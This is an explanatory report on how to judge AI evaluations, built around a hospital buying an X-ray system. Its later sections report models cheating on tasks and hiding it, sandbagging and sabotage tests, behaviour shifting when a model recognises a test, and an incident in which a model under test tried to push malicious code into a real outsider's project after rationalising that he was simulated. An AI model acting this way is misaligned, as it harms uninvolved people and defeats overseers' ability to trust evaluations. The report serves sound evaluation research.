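A developer knows its system best and can test it earliest, but it also gains from a good result and decides what to publish. An outside firm hired by the developer may hope for another contract, and the developer may still control the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A test recorded as "third-party" could therefore be one that the developer scheduled, limited and edited.

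The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI, unlike those about cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, pay them with fees from participating companies, and assign them to companies. This would give auditors much less reason to please the companies they examine. But the fees would be opt-in, so a company that expected a bad audit could stay out.

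"Entirely" is also too strong, since governments test AI models as well. The consultancy EY reports that several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to give NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation access to their models before release. NIST has also started a voluntary programme that scores models on blind test data, which developers have not seen and so cannot train on. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the agency cautioned against reading too much into early results because the programme begins with few datasets and tasks.

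Government testers have no product to sell, but they may want their own country's companies to succeed, and they do not always publish their methods. Marcus (2026) complains in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the White House's framework for testing frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) is still largely secret.

Even a genuinely independent test has limits. If an independent laboratory ran the X-ray system on the vendor's 2,000 images, it would presumably get 95% too. The hospital could then be more confident that the vendor had reported its result honestly, but the images would still come from other hospitals. The hospital could fix that by testing the system on its own images, though the result would be less trustworthy if the staff who ran the test had spent a year campaigning to buy the product.

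### How much the evaluator could see

An honest and skilled evaluator may still learn little if the developer restricts access. This is a small problem for the X-ray system, because the hospital can feed in images and look at the flags. It is a much larger problem for evaluators testing whether a general-purpose model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, because the model may refuse requests that it is able to fulfill.

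*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. With black-box access, an evaluator can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers all the internals and lets the evaluator train the model further.

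Access to a model's output probabilities, and not only its answers, matters most for rare behaviour. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, an evaluator who asks 200 times has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities may be able to estimate how likely that answer is without the model ever producing it.

Evaluators often have little time as well. Charnock and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week to examine Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest assessments on their scale last more than 20 working days, which gives evaluators time to design tests for the particular model and repeat any that go wrong. Charnock and colleagues also define three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

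| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues believe that their levels match three standards in the code: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. This is their own interpretation, and a developer could dispute it. The last row of the table is a concern for anyone who relies on outside evaluations, because a release decision that depends on the results may call for AL3,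 while evaluators often get only black-box access.

Companies have real security reasons for limiting evaluators' access. An evaluator who can see a model's probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. One who learns how to get around the safeguards has information that criminals could use if it leaked. To measure the most a model can do, evaluators sometimes need a version that does not refuse requests, and a malicious evaluator could misuse it. People who assess several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising evaluators' access takes staff time, and a long evaluation may delay a release.

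Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, rooms where evaluators read documents on site, and software interfaces that let them analyse a model without getting a copy. This seems right for documents but less certain for the model itself, since a company cannot undo the theft of a model. Developers are also working on technical solutions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmark results for proprietary models. If neither side has to reveal its secrets to the other, a developer loses one of its better arguments for refusing access.

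A developer's reasons for restricting evaluators' access do not affect the strength of the result. A finding of no dangerous capabilities is much weaker evidence after four days of black-box queries than after a month with full access to the model, so the record should include what access the evaluators had and for how long.

### Auditing the company

Some risks do not show up in any test of a model. For instance, a developer may protect its models poorly from theft, or its managers may ignore warnings from staff. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose auditing the whole company. Auditors with secure access to non-public information would verify the developer's claims about safety and security and compare its systems and practices with relevant standards.

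Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the organisation. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It gives auditors more access to non-public information and relies less on the company's statements.

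Auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about something important only at the highest level, AAL-4. But neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, so a clean audit today still depends partly on the company's honesty. It can also go out of date within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes, so every finding should come with the conditions under which it remains valid.

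The plan also includes safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI and could gain business from such a scheme, but the safeguards are still sensible.

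Outside auditors are also part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks these controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest.

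The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on deadlines in early December. By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim for its board committee to meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

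The auditors' exact role is also unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work, but in the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, their job is to "monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. An auditor who assessed only the controls could confirm that every one worked as designed even though none covered the most serious risk. The deadline for hiring the auditors is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, so the auditors may at first have little to audit against.

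Anyone who wants to rely on the first reports should look for the auditor's access, its financial ties to the company and the exact claims it checked. News that a company has hired an auditor doesn't include these details.

### Why access is not evidence

By September 2026, leading developers had promised outside evaluators more access, and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, had published a commentary on how to make the results useful, *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator with access can gather evidence, but still needs a definite claim to check and a method that could show the claim to be false.

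Cotra (2026), who writes about risks from advanced AI, considers verification and auditing valuable roles for outsiders in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, but worries that the discussion is premature for the gravest risks. In Cotra's view, companies do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that somebody could cleanly verify or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on those benchmarks. White-box access, which lets outsiders examine a model's internals, would not settle these questions on its own.

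This is a strong argument against treating an early audit as proof that a model is safe. It is a weaker argument for delaying audits, because evaluators need access to develop better methods, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to state its claims more precisely. It also applies less to other kinds of claims, because an auditor can already check whether a company restricts who may copy its models or ran the tests its own policy requires.

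The X-ray vendor's claim that its system flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs is of this simpler kind, since a test can refute it. Even for this claim, complete access to the vendor's source code and all 2,000 images would give the hospital no new evidence until somebody examined them.

### The gaps in the X-ray file

The X-ray file lacks much of what the ten fields call for. The results are the best part, since the vendor gives counts as well as percentages and reports portable scanners separately. The file also gives the size of the test set and the number of source hospitals, and it identifies the vendor as the tester. The hospital has no statement of purpose, definition of a collapsed lung, software version, procedure, list of changes, account of the limits, date or signature.

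The number of false alarms is the easiest gap in the test record to fill. The vendor says it tested 2,000 images, so it must already have the system's output for the 1,800 that do not show a collapsed lung, and it could count the flags among them in minutes. If the vendor refused to provide the count, the refusal would also be evidence, as it is in auditing.

Next, the vendor should state the version and the flag setting, because without them the hospital cannot know whether the 95% applies to the product it would be buying. The vendor should also explain how it selected the 2,000 images and who decided which of them show a collapsed lung. If one radiologist decided from the X-ray alone, a small collapse that the radiologist overlooked would count as a healthy lung, and the system would be marked correct for missing it too.

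Overlap between the test images and the training data could inflate the headline figure. Suppose that 50 of the 200 images of collapsed lungs were also in the training set, and that the system flagged all 50. It would then have flagged 140 of the 150 images it had never seen, or about 93%. At that rate the hospital could expect about 13 missed cases a year instead of ten, which is over its limit. The vendor should also say whether the three hospitals supplied any of the training images, since new images from familiar scanners are an easier test than images from elsewhere.

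The hospital also needs to know how many times the vendor ran the test. If the vendor adjusted the flag setting after each run and reported only the best result, 95% is probably too high.

A competent vendor should be able to answer most of these questions from its own files within a week. It may not have recorded some of the information, in which case "we don't know" is more useful than a reconstruction from memory. The hospital needs no access to the model's internals for these questions. Black-box access is also enough for the test on the hospital's own archive, provided that the vendor supplies the exact version it intends to sell and does not see the images beforehand.

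## Checking that the tests measure what the decision needs

Once the vendor has filled the gaps in its record, the hospital will know what the vendor tested. But the hospital's decision depends on how the system will do with its own patients, and the vendor did not test that. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. A result can be valid for a narrow conclusion and worthless for a broad one, so nobody can certify a test as valid in general.

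### Claim, test and assumptions

A decision-maker can check validity by writing down the claim the decision depends on, then what the testers tested, and then the assumptions that connect the two. Writing the claim first works best, because a team that starts with the result tends to word the claim to fit it.

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University policy brief, gives policymakers a similar procedure. The first step is to ask whether the claim is about something a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, or about an abstract quality such as intelligence, which the brief calls a construct. The next steps are to state the claim and review whether the evidence supports it. For example, high marks on a standardised maths test are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

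Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly. If a model scores well, they mostly accept that it can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. They want more evidence before accepting that it can answer specialised scientific questions in general, since GPQA has no medicine, engineering or open-ended questions. A high GPQA score alone gives little support to the claim that the model has general graduate-level reasoning. Supporting that claim would require showing, for example, that GPQA scores correlate with results on real graduate exams and on reasoning tasks outside science.

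The brief describes these ratings as subjective, and they concern GPQA, not the models. A model that does well on GPQA may also be an excellent general reasoner, but the evidence for that has to come from other tests.

The hospital claims that the X-ray system will miss at most ten of the hospital's 200 cases of collapsed lung a year. The vendor tested detection on images from three other hospitals. Inferring the hospital's claim from those test results requires at least five assumptions.

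| Assumption | How it could be false | How the hospital could check |
|---|---|---|
| The answers in the test set are correct | A radiologist overlooked small collapses | Ask who decided, and whether they used more than the X-ray |
| The system detects the collapse itself | It detects the tube that doctors insert to treat it | Score untreated patients separately |
| The test images were new to the system | The vendor also used some of them in training | Test on images the vendor has never had |
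| The test cases resemble the hospital's own | The hospital has sicker patients or more portable scanners | Compare the mix of cases, then test on the archive |
| The installed product works like the tested one | The version differs, or the software loses images | Test the installed system |

To claim that patients will get treatment sooner, the hospital must also assume that doctors act on the flags, which no collection of images can test.

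Salaudeen and colleagues want policymakers to require developers to state, before deployment in critical areas such as healthcare, which claims their evaluations support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims. A hospital can include the same requirement in its purchasing terms without waiting for a law.

### Does the test capture the right quality?

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Testing the X-ray system that learned to recognise chest tubes would fail this standard if the score measured tube detection. In a valid test, the score should depend on how visible the collapsed lung is, and hardly at all on whether there is a tube.

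Tests of general-purpose models can go wrong in more ways, because a model can sometimes reach the right answer by a route the testers did not intend. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an analysis of what it calls cheating, in which a model exploits a task or its environment instead of solving the problem. Every model that AISI had tested for this behaviour attempted it. The models did not reliably report it when asked, and their written reasoning often omitted it. A high score on a hacking exercise might therefore show that a model can hack, or only that it found the answer in the test software. Testers have to examine how the model reached its answer, and a buyer should ask whether they have done so.

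Salaudeen and colleagues list three kinds of validity besides construct and external validity. Content validity means that the test covers all the relevant cases. Criterion validity means that its results agree with an established standard. Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the results, for example whether certain groups lose out. The terms vary between fields, and some researchers treat most of these as parts of construct validity.

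### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply that broader view of construct validity to language-model benchmarks. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models, which left 2,189 articles. They used a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then chose 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Almost every article had a weakness in at least one area.

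Many of the problems begin with how the articles define what they measure. About 78% gave a definition, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Two developers can both report good harmlessness scores but mean different things by "harmlessness".

The tasks were often artificial or chosen for convenience. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took their questions only from data that was already available, and another 27% did so in part. Using available data can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those questions would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

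Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and only 53% gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The last figure is probably the most useful to a decision-maker, because it suggests that when a vendor cites a published benchmark, there is only about an even chance that its creators gave any such evidence.

The review left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be better or worse than the ones it covered. A second reviewer independently answered the questions for 46 articles, and the average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Experts evidently disagree about what counts as a contested definition, for example, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

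Bean and colleagues turn their findings into eight recommendations with a checklist. The checklist is meant for people who create benchmarks, but a buyer can use several items to ask whether the creators said what the benchmark leaves out, checked whether the required answer format adds difficulty, and studied the errors. If a model fails a medical test mainly because it formats its answers badly, the score is weak evidence of its medical knowledge, and a hospital could fix the formatting with a few lines of software.

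### Leaked test questions

A test of reasoning or knowledge stops working once the system has seen the questions, a problem researchers call contamination. Public benchmarks for language models are particularly exposed because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where the questions and often the answers are posted.

Bean and colleagues discuss GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems. When other researchers wrote a similar set, models did significantly worse on it than on the original. If the new problems are equally hard, the models' scores on the old ones partly reflect memorisation. Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school maths, but think contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, has probably contributed to the rise in scores.

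Training data may include part of a test answer or a closely related problem, so contamination can occur without dishonesty or a leak of the exact questions. Developers also compare new training methods on the same popular benchmarks and keep the methods that score best, so over the years the field adapts to those questions.

Benchmark creators can keep some questions secret and compare scores on the secret and public parts. They can also have software generate new questions for every test, or put a unique string in the published files so that developers can find the text and remove it from their training data. The last method depends on developers' cooperation. Careless testing can also expose secret questions, since a developer that sees them during a test can keep a copy.

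An easier solution for the hospital is to use its own archive, which nobody outside it has seen. Similarly, a company that wants to buy a chatbot can test it on a few hundred questions from its own customers.

### The portable scanners as a test of external validity

External validity means that a test result carries over to the setting where people will use the system. A test can have good construct validity but lack external validity. For example, a system may detect collapsed lungs, rather than the tubes used to treat them, on images like those in the test set, but do badly on other kinds of images.

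The vendor's file includes a small comparison of scanner types, because the same system examined images from fixed and portable scanners at the same three hospitals. If the type of scanner made no difference, the system should have flagged about 19 of the 20 collapsed lungs on portable images, but it flagged 17 (85%). The shortfall could be due to chance, but it still suggests that the 95% rate may not hold for portable images.

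The hospital should also ask why the rate might be lower. Patients X-rayed with portable scanners are often lying down because they are too ill to stand. In that position, the air around a collapsed lung tends to collect at the front of the chest, where it is harder to see on an X-ray. If posture is the cause, the system will also miss more collapses in patients who lie down under a fixed scanner, and the hospital would have to restrict its use by posture rather than by scanner. If the cause is poorer image quality, a newer portable scanner might solve the problem. The people who label the images may also overlook more collapses on portable scans, which would make even the 85% too high.

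This experiment tests only one of the many differences between the vendor's setting and the hospital's. The vendor could run another without collecting new data, by reporting each hospital's results separately. Suppose the system flagged 78 of 80 collapsed lungs at one hospital, 67 of 70 at another and 45 of 50 at the third. These add up to the same 190 of 200, but the rates run from 90% to almost 98%. Given that spread, the buyer would have little reason to expect exactly 95% at a fourth hospital.

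Breakdowns like these can expose a failure of external validity, but they cannot establish that a result will hold at the buyer's hospital, because that hospital is not in the data. The planned archive test and pilot would supply evidence from there. But the archive images are from the past, and doctors who know they are being studied in the pilot may read the alerts more carefully than they will a year later.

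### What an average score hides

An average score from a valid test can still be misleading. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (March 2026) responds to NIST's draft guide to automated benchmarks. It draws on a study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with more than 500 benchmark runs. The researchers gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) each task five times, and also varied the wording and the conditions.

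In one study, the same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next under identical conditions. Suppose a hospital is considering two chatbots that each answer 70% of patients' questions correctly. One always fails on the same three topics out of ten, so the hospital can send those topics to a nurse. The other fails at random on 30% of attempts at any topic, so if five patients ask it the same question, the chance that all five get a correct answer is only 17%. The two chatbots have the same average score, but the hospital can work around only the first one's failures.

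The agents also failed when somebody reworded an instruction, even though they often coped well with real technical faults, such as a service that did not respond. Most could not predict which tasks they would get wrong, so users could not rely on them to ask for help at the right moment.

Averages also give every error the same weight. Two X-ray systems might each miss ten of 200 collapsed lungs. If one misses tiny collapses that would have healed without treatment and the other misses collapses that are about to kill the patient, a hospital should not consider them equally good. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how much errors vary in severity, along with the average.

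Among models released from early 2024 to late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers used a limited set of benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. Models have improved much since then, so the figures may no longer hold for current ones. But a buyer still cannot infer consistency from accuracy, and can measure it with little extra work by running the same cases several times. How much consistency the buyer needs depends on the use. An agent that is right 90% of the time may work well as an assistant to someone who checks its work but poorly as that person's replacement.

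### Why bad and clean results carry different weight

Many tests of general-purpose models look for dangerous abilities or tendencies, such as an ability to help with a cyberattack or a tendency to deceive. Testers who see the behavior know that the model is capable of it, but a model that doesn't show it during the test might still do so under other conditions.

A bad test result can change the probability that a model has a dangerous tendency much more than a clean result does. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have the tendency, and that a test detects it in half of them and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. Fourteen models then get a bad result, and ten of them have the tendency, so a bad result raises the probability from 20% to 71%. The other 86 models get a clean result, but ten of them also have the tendency, so a clean result lowers the probability only from 20% to 12%.

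If the test instead reveals the tendency in only 10% of the models that have it, a clean result lowers the probability from 20% to 19%, which is almost no information. A bad result is also weaker evidence, because four of every six would be false alarms. The weight of a clean result depends on how likely the test was to find the problem if it existed, and evaluators should say what they know about that likelihood.

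A detection rate can be low because the evaluators did too little elicitation, which means using better prompts, better tools, more attempts or more computing time to draw out what a model can do. Standard tests cap how much computing an agent may use, and AISI found that raising the cap changes both the measured capability and how difficult a task agents can solve. In a separate study with the security company Irregular, AISI found that evaluators need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in cybersecurity. An agent that fails a task on a small budget may therefore be able to solve it on a larger one.

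How hard evaluators should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the claim they are testing. A hospital that wants to know whether a chatbot gives good advice should test it as patients will use it, and an ability that appears only after a week of expert prompting is irrelevant. That week of prompting is the right test for a regulator who wants to know whether criminals could misuse the model, because criminals have time to do the same.

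A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which evaluators call "sandbagging", or, if it has a harmful aim, wait for a better opportunity. In November 2025, AISI reported that it had found no sabotage of safety research by three Anthropic models, but added that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, which its method might not catch. In April 2026, it reported that in tests of whether models would continue sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview actively did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution in interpreting its results because its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour and models were getting better at recognising tests.

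### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may change its behavior, so the result may not show how it behaves in use. The X-ray system lacks this ability, but leading general-purpose models have it.

The clearest evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour comes from a joint project between Apollo Research and OpenAI, in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) summarises the results. When the researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, the share of cases in which it took covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers edited these passages directly, the changes in behaviour are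 hard to attribute to anything else.

AISI encountered the problem in a more serious setting in July 2026, while testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests run under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and tried to get malicious code into the software project of a real, uninvolved person. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, so an evaluator who ran the exercise only once would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

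### What the replays changed

In AISI's full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools that could not reach the internet. During long tasks, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step in the attack, added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's owner was outside the scope of the exercise, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. They ran 225 replays for each model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification. Separately, they asked the model direct questions about the owner.

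About four clarifications were enough for Mythos 5 to usually answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in every replay. An explicit section in the summary telling it not to attack had a large effect, although the model still went ahead in three of 25 replays.

An evaluator who only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have found no problem. The questions lacked construct validity for the release decision because they measured the model's stated judgement, and the decision depends on its conduct. Long simulations, which do test conduct, cost far more to run. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said that attacking would cause harm. For some of them, the gap between answers and conduct was smaller when the researchers asked only whether the owner was real.

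Mythos 5 often justified the attack by concluding, for poor reasons, that the owner was simulated. When asked directly about this, it pointed in 90% of its answers to a file suggesting that the owner worked with an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. In 12%, it cited the date being 2026, although that was the correct date. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that made the attack acceptable.

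For this reason, they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Mythos 5 made the same statement about a real person, so a developer should not dismiss such a result on the grounds that the model knew nobody could get hurt, even though doing so would be convenient. OpenAI has also found models describing their situation as a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic from ordinary use.

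### Lower attack rates in newer models

To see whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
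|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models have perfect scores, but the scores do not mean the same thing. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is also doubtful, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model ran out of room for its reasoning before the exercise ended. It might have gone further with more room.

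Opus 5.5 looks best, since it mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. However, the Claude models that came after Mythos 5 were also much more likely to recognise the exercise as a test of their alignment, both during the runs and when the researchers asked them afterwards what it was for. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs and identified an alignment test 45% of the time when asked. The newer models may have attacked less because they are better aligned or because they noticed the test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not determine which.

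Anthropic is more optimistic. In its September analysis of similar incidents, it reported that biased reasoning had decreased across its models over time and suggested that changes in its training caused the decrease. This suggestion deserves some weight because Anthropic knows its training methods and AISI does not. But it is still a hypothesis from the models' developer, and better training and greater awareness could both have contributed.

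By contrast, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it may attack less often when it believes the consequences are real. Even so, the attacks were outside its assigned task, and a buyer would be unwise to assume that it can always tell a simulation from reality.

All of these tests involved hacking exercises, so they offer little guidance on how the models behave, for example, in a hospital's billing office. The evidence is also weaker because Opus 5, one of the models under test, ran the simulations and classified the results.

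### Looking inside the model

If a model's behaviour in a test is no longer reliable evidence, evaluators can look for other kinds of evidence. Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators should now assume that evaluation awareness is always present and affects every result they obtain with black-box access.

In its view, evaluators need at least the model's full written reasoning, the ability to train it further, and versions with weaker safeguards. They also need the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer, because a model can register that it is being tested without writing this down. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 0.8% of cases, while analysis of the internals suggested it in 6.5%.

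Developers can also suppress the internal patterns associated with a model's awareness of being tested, so that it behaves more as if the situation were real. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and saw some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have the same tool whenever the developer uses it. Apollo's business is testing models for deception, so it would benefit from better access, but its request is reasonable because a developer that considers the method necessary for its own tests can hardly argue that outside evaluators don't need it.

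AISI had the full written reasoning of all eight models and still could not distinguish better alignment from greater awareness. Written reasoning may also become less useful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than they expected.

AISI's study did not use activations, so it is not a fair test of everything Apollo Research proposes. But activations need interpretation too. A pattern that researchers associate with awareness of being tested may also respond to something else, such as unusual or artificial text, and there is no independent record of the model's awareness to check it against. Suppressing the pattern may also have side effects, so a change in behaviour might not be due to reduced awareness. For comparison, evaluators could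 suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength. If misbehaviour rises only when they suppress the awareness pattern, it becomes much more convincing that awareness was limiting the misbehaviour.

Even with perfect access to a model, evaluators can still run an unrealistic test. If they establish that the model behaved well in a hacking exercise without recognising it as a test, they have still learned only how it behaves in hacking exercises. A decision-maker given a clean result on a general-purpose model should therefore ask how often the model recognised the test, how its behaviour changed when the evaluators suppressed that recognition, and how closely the tasks resembled the intended use. If the evaluators could not answer the first two questions, the clean result is weak evidence of how the model will behave when it believes it is not being tested.

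## Working out how many tests are needed

A test can measure the right quality in the right kind of patient and still mislead, because the score also depends on which cases happened to be in the test set. If the X-ray vendor had collected a different 200 images of collapsed lungs from the same three hospitals, its system might have flagged 186 or 194 of them. The hospital can calculate how large such chance differences are likely to be, and how many cases are needed to make them small enough for its decision.

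### The interval around 95%

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit a test result reasonably well. The X-ray system's true rate is the share of collapsed lungs it would flag in an endless supply of images like those in the test set.

If the true rate were 90%, scores on samples of 200 would scatter around 90% with a standard error (roughly, their typical distance from the true rate) of 2.1 percentage points, the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 200. The vendor's 95% would be 2.4 standard errors too high. Chance produces a gap of more than 1.96 standard errors only about 5% of the time, so 90% is a poor fit. The Wilson interval, a standard method, contains every rate that passes this check. For 190 out of 200, it runs from about 91.0% to 97.3%.

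If its patients resemble the vendor's, the hospital should therefore expect between five and 18 missed cases a year, and its limit is ten. The system meets a 90% requirement even allowing for chance, but the hospital needs 95%, which lies well inside the interval.

For the portable scanners, the system flagged 17 of 20 collapses, so the interval runs from about 64% to 95%. The system may do almost as well on those images as on the rest, or it may miss more than a third of the collapses.

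The 95% in "95% confidence interval" means that if many vendors ran tests like this one and calculated their intervals in the same way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The 95% is unrelated to the system's score. The interval accounts only for chance in which cases the vendor collected, not for differences between hospitals.

### What more cases would buy

More cases narrow the interval, but slowly. The table shows how many cases of collapsed lung a test must include to raise the lower limit if the score stays at 95%.

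| Lower limit | Collapsed lungs needed | Time for the hospital to see that many |
|---|---|---|
| 91% | About 200 | 1 year |
| 93% | About 630 | 3 years |
| 94% | About 2,170 | 11 years |
| 94.5% | About 8,000 | 40 years |

Halving the distance between the score and the lower limit takes roughly four times as many cases. Only images that show a collapsed lung count towards these totals, so another 10,000 images of healthy chests would add nothing to what the hospital knows about missed cases.

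The table has no row for 95% because no sample can show that a system's rate exceeds 95% if its true rate is exactly 95%. A larger sample only brings the lower limit closer to 95%. A vendor can demonstrate that its product meets a threshold only if the product is somewhat better than the threshold.

Suppose a system's true rate is 97%. A score of 97% on about 460 cases would put the lower limit at 95%. But the system has only about an even chance of scoring that high, so a test of this size would reject a good product about half the time. With about 810 cases, the product would have an 80% chance of passing, a probability known as the power of the test. A buyer that sets a strict requirement but tests on a small sample will reject many products that deserve to pass.

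The hospital's archive has about 400 collapsed lungs. If the system flags 95% of them, the interval will run from 92.4% to 96.7%, which means between seven and 15 missed cases a year. This evidence is better than the vendor's and comes from the right patients, but it doesn't settle whether the system stays within the limit of ten. If 40 of the 400 are from portable scanners and the system flags 34 of those, the interval for portable images will be 71% to 93%. The hospital would then have good evidence that the system falls short of 95% on portable images, but not of how far short it falls.

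Adding the vendor's 200 cases to the archive's 400 would narrow the interval, but it would then apply to a mixture of four hospitals, only one of which is the buyer.

### Two accuracies from one benchmark

The X-ray system presumably gives the same output each time it receives the same image. If so, its accuracy on the vendor's 200 images is exactly 95%, and the interval expresses uncertainty only about its accuracy on other images of the same kind. Language models are more complicated because their answers can vary from run to run.

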